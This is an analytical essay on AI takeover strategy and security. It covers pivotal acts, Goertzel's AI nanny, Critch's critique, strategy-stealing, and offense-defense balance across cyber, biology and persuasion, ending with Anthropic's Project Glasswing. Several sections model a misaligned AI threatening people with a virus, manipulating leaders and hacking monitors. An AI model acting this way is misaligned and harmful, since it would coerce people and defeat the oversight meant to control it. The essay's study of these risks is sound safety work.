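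Yudkowsky also considered a world in which one hostile AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no friendly AI could stop people from building more AIs. He compared this to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. However rare hostile AIs were, one would eventually arrive. He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely, but saw no way to survive it. An AI that deliberately stayed weak wouldn't help unless it could still prevent stronger ones.

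He thought the first-mover case was the most likely because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, like the one that put humans so far ahead of chimpanzees. To illustrate the speed, he imagined an AI that solved the protein folding problem, ordered custom proteins by courier and began building its own molecular machinery within about a week. AI largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and no such machinery followed. But the system that did it, AlphaFold, was a narrow tool that couldn't make plans, so this is evidence only that predicting protein structures wasn't the main obstacle.

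Yudkowsky was not certain of any of this. He advised preparing for a first mover partly because a plan that assumes slow progress would fail disastrously if a jump occurred, while work on making AI safe would still be useful if the jump never came. This is a convincing reason to do safety research early, but a less convincing reason to plan to stop everyone else's AI, because such a plan can do harm even if no jump happens.

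Researchers later called the first mover's task a "pivotal act." Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. By late 2021 people used the term for an event that decisively wins, or makes winning far more likely. Preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence would count, but curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't. Copying fifty researchers into computers and running them 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people would also count, since they could spend what felt to them like centuries on making AI safe.

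Arbital also uses the analogy of a deck of cards, in which red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. If a tenth of the aces are red, the first ace dealt has a 10 per cent chance of being red, however slowly someone deals. Raising the proportion to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 per cent wouldn't. By this definition, any benefit from slowing AI down depends on how people use the extra time.

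### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a first mover that would be temporary. It would be a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help end disease and scarcity, and it would stop people from developing anything that threatened its ability to do its job. Its designers would program it not to change its goals or rapidly increase its intelligence, and to avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

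Goertzel's argument has four factual premises: nobody can realistically halt technology, small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, people will be less and less able to monitor those groups, and a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that can make itself vastly more intelligent and still be good for humanity. He adds the value judgement that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever.

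The fourth premise is the weakest. *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, cites an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny requires solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's design avoids one of these problems, since a machine that doesn't rewrite itself doesn't have to preserve its goals through the rewrite. Its designers would still have to state those goals correctly. Goertzel's safeguard is to instruct the machine to be open-minded about whether it has misunderstood its instructions. He admits that the machine could misunderstand this instruction too, and by then it would control the robots.

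Goertzel also discusses how such an AI could be installed. He says this would take either one party acting without permission or much closer cooperation among powerful governments than exists today, and he considers both conceivable.

Yudkowsky later argued that keeping the first mover weak would not avoid the danger. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act by which an AI too limited to be dangerous could stop every other project. If such an act didn't need a powerful AI, he reasoned, people could do it now. His example of a strong enough act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI.

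### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that one careless project might be enough. But he argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a company shouldn't plan to shut down its rivals by force, whether through hacking, robots that destroy hardware, or threats. He argues that the plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out.

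The company would have to hire people comfortable with attacking other organisations. Outsiders would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its staff would stop trusting one another. Former employees would tell competitors about the plan. The competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would work faster and take more risks to build powerful AI first. If the company built a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

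Critch also argues that the danger of other projects shows that somebody has to be able to stop them, but not that an AI company should do it or that it should use its own AI. Long before a company has an AI that could do this, he says, it will have surprising results that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

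The evidence since 2022 has mostly strengthened Critch's case. In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies were weeks or months apart, so a company preparing to disable its rivals couldn't count on being the only one able to try. If governments would sabotage a project that came close to dominating the world, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, then announcing a pivotal act would be likely to provoke an attack. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly raised the possibility that AI could escape control, which has started a debate about slowing down, much as Critch hoped. The evidence hasn't persuaded everyone, though, and LeCun went to Seoul and argued against slowing down.

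One commenter on Critch's essay identified the main disagreement. People who favour a pivotal act usually don't believe the United Nations or anyone else can be persuaded in time, and "humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Another described a trade-off in which a group with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch replied with an example of what many institutions could do together. They could make the whole internet much more secure and build a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Different states and companies would install different parts, so no single state or company would take control of the world.

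Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be honest about how frightening any effective measure would be. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there, and how often it would be wrong. A monitoring system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI might also be complex enough for that AI to hack.

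These are serious problems for the pulse network, but they don't justify the company acting alone. It would face the same questions about false alarms and foreign countries, with less information and nobody's consent. Critch's approach is slower, though, and may be too slow if AI improves as quickly as Christiano now fears.

### Defensive acceleration

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way for many defenders to stay safe without anyone policing the world, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. LeCun expects fast progress in general to favour the good side, whereas Buterin wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He favours those that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, software that is very hard to hack, and tools that help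 people judge what is true.

If protection is cheap enough for a town or a company to look after itself, it matters less who has the most powerful AI. How cheap it can get depends on the relative costs of attack and defence, which differ greatly between fields such as software and biology. Even Buterin doesn't rely completely on cheap protection. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested that if superintelligence seemed close and milder measures weren't enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. This would need worldwide control over hardware, much like Critch's network.

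### Strategy-stealing

LeCun, Naam and Buterin need a reason to think that a well-intentioned majority would keep its advantage against an AI that might be smarter than any person. Christiano offered one based on an argument from the mathematics of games.

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. There are no draws, so one player must be able to force a win. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's winning strategy herself. If the strategy ever required the cell where her extra stone already stood, she could place another stone anywhere and carry on. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win. But both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

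The argument works only if both players have the same options and if making an extra move never hurts a player. It fails in chess, where having to move can ruin a good position. It also proves only that the first player has a winning strategy, without showing what that strategy is.

Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), replaced the extra move with extra resources. Suppose that a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. There are now 100 players of equal size competing for a fixed total. If all of them use the AI's strategy equally well, then by symmetry

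expected share of each player = 1/100

expected share of all the people together = 99 × 1/100 = 99%

The result is the same however clever the AI's strategy is, because the 99 groups are using it too. A majority can split up and act like many small players, but a player with 1 per cent of the world's resources can't copy a plan that takes 99 per cent of them.

An aligned AI could quite plausibly keep up with a misaligned one in ordinary business. If a misaligned AI makes money by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can design them too and pay the profits into its principal's account. Christiano wants people to gain flexible influence, which they can use later for whatever they decide they want, so they don't have to settle what a good future looks like before competing for it.

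The argument holds only if people start with most of the resources and have aligned AI as capable as the misaligned one. Every route to influence must also be open to both sides, the total they compete for must stay the same, and the groups must not waste their resources fighting one another.

The starting share may be the least secure of these conditions. A terrorist with a stolen model might well have much less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power. But if the most widely used model turned out to be misaligned, its copies would already be running in the offices, banks and data centres that make up the people's share. The misaligned AI might then operate half of everything, even if people legally owned 99 per cent of it.

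### When copying fails

Christiano treats strategy-stealing as a default assumption and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If nobody can build an aligned AI as capable as the misaligned one, people can't use the same strategies it does.

An aligned AI might also be slower, because people have to test it and approve its plans, or because it refuses to do things that a misaligned AI would do without hesitation. Whether this matters depends on whether the cost is paid once or continually. If alignment cost people a tenth of their resources at the start and nothing afterwards, they would still have about 89 times as much as the AI. If it makes their resources grow more slowly, the loss compounds. Let c be the share of growth speed that alignment costs, and N the number of times the misaligned AI has doubled its resources. Then

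people's resources ÷ AI's resources = 99 × 2^(−cN)

The AI draws level when N is about 6.6 ÷ c.

| Growth speed lost to alignment | Time until the AI draws level, if it doubles every year | Time until the AI draws level, if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 660 years | about 55 years |
| 10% | about 66 years | about 5½ years |
| 25% | about 27 years | about 27 months |
| 50% | about 13 years | about 13 months |

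People have decades to reduce a modest disadvantage if growth is slow, but only a few years in an intelligence explosion. The table assumes that they don't use their 99 per cent in other ways in the meantime, such as to confiscate the AI's computers.

#### Strategies that people can't copy

Some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. If the AI disables everyone else's computers, the other groups can't then do the same to it. They could strike first, but then the contest depends on timing and surprise, and a share of 99 per cent is much less of an advantage. Taylor's symmetry argument applies when players choose their strategies on equal terms, and doesn't cover cases where one acts before the others have decided what to do.

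People may also reject a good strategy because they don't understand it. An owner who vetoes every plan she can't understand gives up all the plans that only a superhuman AI can understand. The researcher Wei Dai argued in the comments on Christiano's post that this creates a conflict between safety and success, because an AI that defers to people will repeat their mistakes while a misaligned rival exploits those mistakes.

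Christiano answered that the owner could tell the AI to make money and make sure that she stays in control of it, without giving detailed orders about how. Wei Dai found this confusing because some of Christiano's earlier work had described AIs with much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Broad instructions make an AI more competitive but harder to supervise, so the conflict remains unless people can tell whether the AI is carrying them out faithfully. Christiano also worried that many people would carelessly hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

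#### What people need

An AI that wants only paperclips can put all its resources into growth, while people also want to eat, bring up children and enjoy themselves, mostly now. If people devoted only a tenth of their 99 per cent of resources to long-run influence, they would be competing with 9.9 units against the AI's 1, and the AI could expect about 9 per cent of the influence over the future instead of 1 per cent. That is a large gain for the AI, but people would still have most of the influence. The danger is greater if people consume so much each year that their resources double only half as often as the AI's, as in the last row of the table.

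Human values are also much harder to describe than the goal of making paperclips, but people can gain flexible influence first and describe their values later. A billion dollars or a million chips will serve a complicated purpose as well as a simple one. However, people have to survive long enough to choose that purpose, which requires breathable air and a stable climate. A misaligned AI could pollute the planet to grow faster, and people could not do the same without making it uninhabitable for themselves.

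#### Threats and manipulation

A misaligned AI could threaten people because they are fragile. Suppose it controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. It demands more, and threatens to release a virus with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone if people refuse. If they refuse and it carries out the threat, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping their 99 per cent, which is worth about 79 per cent on average. By this calculation, they would do better to hand over anything up to nearly 20 per cent of the world's resources. They can't make the same threat in return, because the virus would kill them and leave the AI's computers running.

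Commenters on Critch's essay suggested that people could commit to severe retaliation, or to never giving in, so that a threat would gain the AI nothing. They also suggested that good monitoring might reveal the AI's plan before it was ready. Refusing to give in is probably the right policy, but the AI has to believe that people would stick to it with everyone's life at stake, and they might not.

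Manipulation could take fewer resources than a threat. A misaligned AI needn't defeat 99 groups if it can persuade the leaders of 60 of them to trust it, and it can tell each leader whatever works. An aligned AI can't manipulate its own principal into making better decisions without taking over those decisions. The aligned AI could screen messages for lies and pressure, which might work well, but people would then depend on it for much of what they knew about the world.

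#### When everyone can lose

Taylor's argument is about dividing a fixed total, so one player's loss is always another's gain. But a war can shrink the total. People may value ninety-nine per cent of a ruined world less than half of an intact one, so they might make concessions to avoid a war they would win.

Some strategies could also destroy the world by accident. Suppose the AI rushes out a dangerous new technology that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If 99 groups of people keep up with the AI by copying the same strategy, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 87 per cent.

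People would do better to use their 99 per cent of the resources to stop the AI from taking the risk. That is far more than they need if they act early and together. But the 99 groups would first have to agree on which risks to forbid, and then give somebody the power to enforce the ban on all of them. That would again require the monopoly on force that TIME's interviewer asked LeCun about.

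## Why attack and defence are not symmetrical

Strategy-stealing works only if both sides have the same options, and attackers and defenders usually have different ones. A burglar needs one unlocked window, but the householder has to lock every window and still be able to get in and out. If both get equally clever help, the burglar's chances may go up or down, because the helpers have different work to do.

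*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* describes the difference as a logical one, in which an attacker has to show that a weakness exists and a defender has to make sure that none does. It argues that a defensive AI would still need broadly all the abilities of the AI it faces, because both have to understand the same systems and search them for the same weaknesses. If so, people couldn't use weak AI to contain strong AI. But defenders can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks without finding each weakness, however good the attacker's AI is. For example, they can prove mathematically that a program can never make a certain kind of error.

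### What each side has to do

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Many of them also apply outside computing. Attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal. A gang that wants a ransom can look at a thousand organisations, pick the one with the worst security, and wait until somebody publishes a new flaw. Each organisation has to prepare for theft, sabotage and extortion all year round. If guarding one organisation costs as much as attacking it, guarding all thousand costs a thousand times as much as attacking one.

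Destruction is often easy for a related reason. A power station stops if any essential part fails, so a saboteur has to break only one, while the owner has to protect them all.

Defenders also have to be reliable. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a botched defence can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries and grounded airlines. Organisations therefore test a fix before they install it, and staff may need permission to wipe a machine or shut down a service. If an AI finds a flaw and writes the fix in an hour, but the organisation takes three weeks to approve it, an attacker with the same AI has three weeks to get in. This handicap may be smaller than it looks, since *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant difference between attacking and defending AIs in live contests when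 a defence counted only if it kept services running. However, such contests don't include the delay of getting a fix approved.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that a defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners do, whereas a hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and pay helpers with stolen money. A private security company's AI could protect its clients but would have few rights to act on anyone else's computers. A police AI could act only in its own country, and only after someone had broken a law. An army's or secret service's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers might themselves threaten citizens.

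Staying within the law also has advantages, such as public trust, legal funding and the cooperation of the authorities. Defenders also design the systems that intruders try to enter. They can monitor their own networks openly and run the largest model their machines can support. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to use a small model, or send very little data to a large one elsewhere. Two sides with the same AI may therefore be unable to use it equally well during a break-in.

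### Three hundred attempts

The usual argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, the defender would have to let through only about one attempt in 5,800. If AI lets the attacker make 3,000 attempts instead of 300, the defender has to cut the success rate per attempt from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent just to keep the overall chance at 95 per cent.

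But the formula assumes that nobody learns anything from the earlier attempts. Suppose the attacker tries the same trick on one target after another. Defenders notice some of the failures, and the first time they notice one, they immediately send everybody a fix. Let d be the share of failed attempts that they notice. Over a long series of attempts, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the fix arrives is

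p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Share of failed attempts that defenders notice | Chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

Even poor detection helps a great deal if defenders share what they learn. The attacker can respond by using a different trick each time, or by attacking all 300 targets at once, before defenders can share a fix. AI makes both easier, so defenders need to share fixes faster as attacks speed up.

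Targets may also share a weakness. Suppose all 300 run identical software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker knows a way into it. Then there is a 1 per cent chance that every target falls and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The average number of break-ins is still three, as with independent attempts, but a country can cope with losing three hospitals' computers much more easily than with losing 300. Varied software makes a mass failure less likely but at least one break-in more likely, so it is safer only if a single break-in would not be fatal. Lohn suggests that defenders could have AI deliberately vary its designs, which is hard to organise among human programmers.

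Layered defences change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, avoid antivirus software and then move data without anyone noticing. If four independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts, only one in 10,000 gets through all of them, and the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts falls to about 3 per cent. But if 1 per cent of attempts use an administrator's stolen password that opens every layer, the chance rises back to about 95 per cent.

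otto.barten and Martin recommend layers, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They also propose a "single domain theorem", which says that if attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true by definition, so it isn't much of a theorem. Still, it is a useful warning that excellent computer security can't make up for an undefended route through biology.

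Finally, a successful attack may not matter much if the defender can recover. Backups, manual controls and paper ballots limit what an intruder can achieve. A company that loses a day's work in each break-in can survive several a year. But recovery can't bring back the dead or make a stolen secret private again, and automation can remove the means of recovery. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can drive by hand after an attack. The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once is therefore strongest for harm that nobody can undo.

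### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders even if AI makes both more productive by the same factor. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

The software model is the simpler one. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D of them at random and fixes them. Since a share (N − D) ÷ N of all flaws remains unfixed,

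flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table gives the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few of a system's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more ways in. Once each side finds more than half, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, so outspending the defender doesn't help much. If a system has 100 flaws and the defender has fixed 90, an attacker who finds all 100 can use only ten.

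In an invasion, too, equal growth in both forces can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for at most 1,000 attackers, and each defender at a crossing stops two of them. With 1,000 troops on each side, the defender puts 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 200 and gets 800 through. With 3,000 each, the attacker sends 1,000 to each of three crossings, loses 600 at each and gets 1,200 through in total. With 5,000 each, the defender has 500 at every crossing, which is enough to stop everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France in 1940 was at an intermediate stage, since its fortified Maginot Line left gaps in the north, apparently in part because extending it would have cost too much, and the German plan exploited them.

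They give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. A fully defended point must hold against any attack. The defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Until then, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point, and only then.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but AI also writes a lot of new software. If the system grows from 100 flaws to 1,000 and each side still finds 90, the attacker can use 82 of the flaws it finds instead of 9. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it, but attackers can still use it until users install the fix.

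It also matters whether the two sides find the same flaws. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that finds a million flaws and an inferior attacking AI that finds a thousand. If both search at random and there are 1,010,000 flaws, about ten of the attacker's thousand will still be open. If the defensive AI finds everything the attacking AI does, none will. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do, which would help defenders even before they have found most of the flaws.

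The result assumes that both sides invest, so it doesn't apply to a small clinic that can't afford the new tools. Not every model produces the same result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race in which AI improves the abilities of both attackers and defenders of the financial system. In this model, the attackers' advantage in causing system-wide damage grows over time, and changing the structure of the system becomes more valuable the faster the attackers improve.

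### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern gives defenders reason for hope if they can survive the early period. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which that hope might be misplaced. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which represent beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which represent harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

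Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could have banned the research, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the secret, and glass and metal are too common to confiscate. Bostrom thinks it was luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

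Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People in this condition also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

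Bostrom's argument is an extreme version of the one about 300 attempts. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. Bostrom estimates that making people kind enough to halve their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several factors of ten how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. If one is enough, having 4,000 instead of 8,000 makes no difference.

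Like Buterin, Bostrom supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but doing so can't remove a danger if destruction remains easier than protection no matter how far technology advances. The only general solutions he sees are extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. To illustrate the first, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he considers them well known. Those dangers are large, since whoever controlled the tags would be well placed to make their own rule permanent.

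Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence against it, because a single black ball would be enough. LeCun's police can protect people only if no such technology exists or if the police have far greater powers than they have now.

### Biology, physical force and persuasion

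Bostrom's concern is most immediate in biology. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that RAND researchers identified five broad differences between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour attackers. A disease spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and deliver vaccines. A small amount of a dangerous agent costs much less than billions of vaccine doses. Defenders also have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

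AI doesn't speed up every step equally, though. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that it helps mainly with computer work, and that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. In a trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis according to which the barrier is overstated.

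The defenders' slowest steps are detection, testing and manufacture. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that health systems often identify an outbreak after it has begun to spread, and recommends AI-assisted monitoring of sources such as wastewater. If cases double every five days, they multiply about 4,000 times in 60 days, and starting the same response ten days earlier means a quarter as many cases when it takes effect. Vaccine design is already quick. Aghuff's *The Defender's Advantage* points out that messenger RNA technology took a COVID-19 vaccine from a published genetic sequence to the clinic in about two months. General vaccination began about nine months later because trials and factories take time, and AI can shorten these steps much less than it can shorten design.

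A physical attack may last minutes, but producing the weapons takes months or years. AI can quickly improve how drones find targets and coordinate, but mines, factories and shipping change slowly. This delay gives defenders some warning, unless a hostile AI takes over existing weapons or pays or blackmails people to act for it, as otto.barten and Martin suggest it might. Protecting a missile base then depends partly on computer security and on whether its staff resist bribes.

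Land armies have traditionally had the advantage in defence, and a common rule of thumb is that attackers need three times as many troops as the defenders at the point where they try to break through. With missiles, however, more get through as the attack grows, even if the defender adds interceptors in proportion. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. About 9 per cent of the missiles get through, which is roughly one in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough swarms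 would eventually favour the defender.

There is less evidence about persuasion. otto.barten and Martin call their estimates for all these fields speculative and describe the current balance in this one as unclear. An attacker may need to win over only one person with the right password or authority, while the defender has to protect everyone who has either. If an organisation has 300 such employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of falling for a trick, there is again a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. A fraud can take one telephone call, but gaining an official's trust may take months. AI speeds up both by writing convincing messages and keeping up thousands of conversations at once.

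AI can also help people check claims, but checking tends to be slower than inventing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of false reports of security flaws, which a language model can write in seconds and an expert may need hours or days to review. Defenders can't prepare for every lie because the supply is unlimited, but they can adopt rules that work whatever the lie is, such as requiring two people to approve a payment or calling back on a known number. These rules are much less useful when the manipulator is an AI adviser that the victim chose and trusts.

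Biology has general defences of this kind too. Clean indoor air, which Buterin recommends, reduces the spread of even airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, so defenders don't have to prepare separately for each one. Such measures remove much of the advantage attackers gain from choosing their weapon.

### Whether better defences are enough

An essay from The Course Correct criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the hope that innovation alone can make defenders safe. It argues that there is no single offence–defence balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting whom and what each side wants. In its main example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out one neighbour. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive investment makes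 a far worse attack more likely.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily to prevent wars, and the wars that do happen are large. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive. A partial improvement in defence, from a large attack advantage to a moderate one, could therefore make both states worse off. The model is a poor guide to conflict with a hostile AI, because a short war would still be catastrophic if it ended with one side wiping out the other.

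Defenders may have the advantage because they are numerous, rich and able to work in the open. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* lists funding, infrastructure and open science as advantages that governments, companies and research institutions have over people who must work in secret, though cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode these advantages. aghuff adds that an attacker has to succeed at one specific thing without being caught, while defenders can build general tools and use them against threats they have never seen. Lohn notes that in computing even attackers help defenders, who study the hacking tools that attackers share with one another.

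Defenders have to turn these advantages into working protection before they need it, because wealth they have not yet spent protects nobody when an outbreak starts, and they can adapt only to attacks they survive. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at an American national laboratory, says in its summary of a 2026 workshop that the technologies for a strong biological defence are now largely available, but that nobody has joined them into a layered system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that AI tools for biodefence need data, test sites and experts in place before a crisis.

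The critics are therefore right about innovation *alone*, but their argument is weaker against some defences than others. The Course Correct itself describes some protective biotechnology as very promising, while warning that missile defences can be highly destabilising. A country behind a missile shield can attack with less fear of retaliation, so its rivals have a reason to strike before the shield is finished. Wastewater monitoring and clean indoor air give rivals much less reason to strike first.

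## What AI has done for attackers and defenders of software

Software security is the only field where attackers and defenders both already use strong AI, so it is the best place to check the general arguments about attack and defence against real events. So far, AI has made flaws much easier to find and quicker to exploit, but has sped up repairs far less.

### The race to fix a flaw

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner wouldn't allow, such as read private files. A researcher who finds one normally tells the program's maintainers in private. The maintainers check the report and release a correction, called a patch. The flaw usually gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers by convention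 publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after the patch comes out if the maintainers finish early.

Attackers who find a software flaw first can exploit it before a patch exists, which is called a zero-day attack. They can also wait until the flaw is public and target anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Waiting takes less skill because the patch and the published description show attackers where to look.

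The timetable works only if everyone who knows about a flaw keeps quiet until the patch is out. The security researcher Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, describes a case from November 2026 in which a blog post revealed a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Six hours used to give an attacker only a small head start, but the advantage is much larger if AI can write the attack.

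AI also helps defenders find flaws, and it can draft the patch. But people still mostly decide whether a reported flaw is real, whether the patch breaks anything else, and when a hospital can restart its computers to install it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. The project, called Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. LeCun would instead have published the model and trusted the good side to use it better.

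Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

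Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

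If the checked flaws were typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were both real and serious, and the 75 patches had closed about 2 per cent of them. Someone else with an equally good model could have searched the same projects and found most of the rest still open. Anthropic said so few patches had been counted because most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

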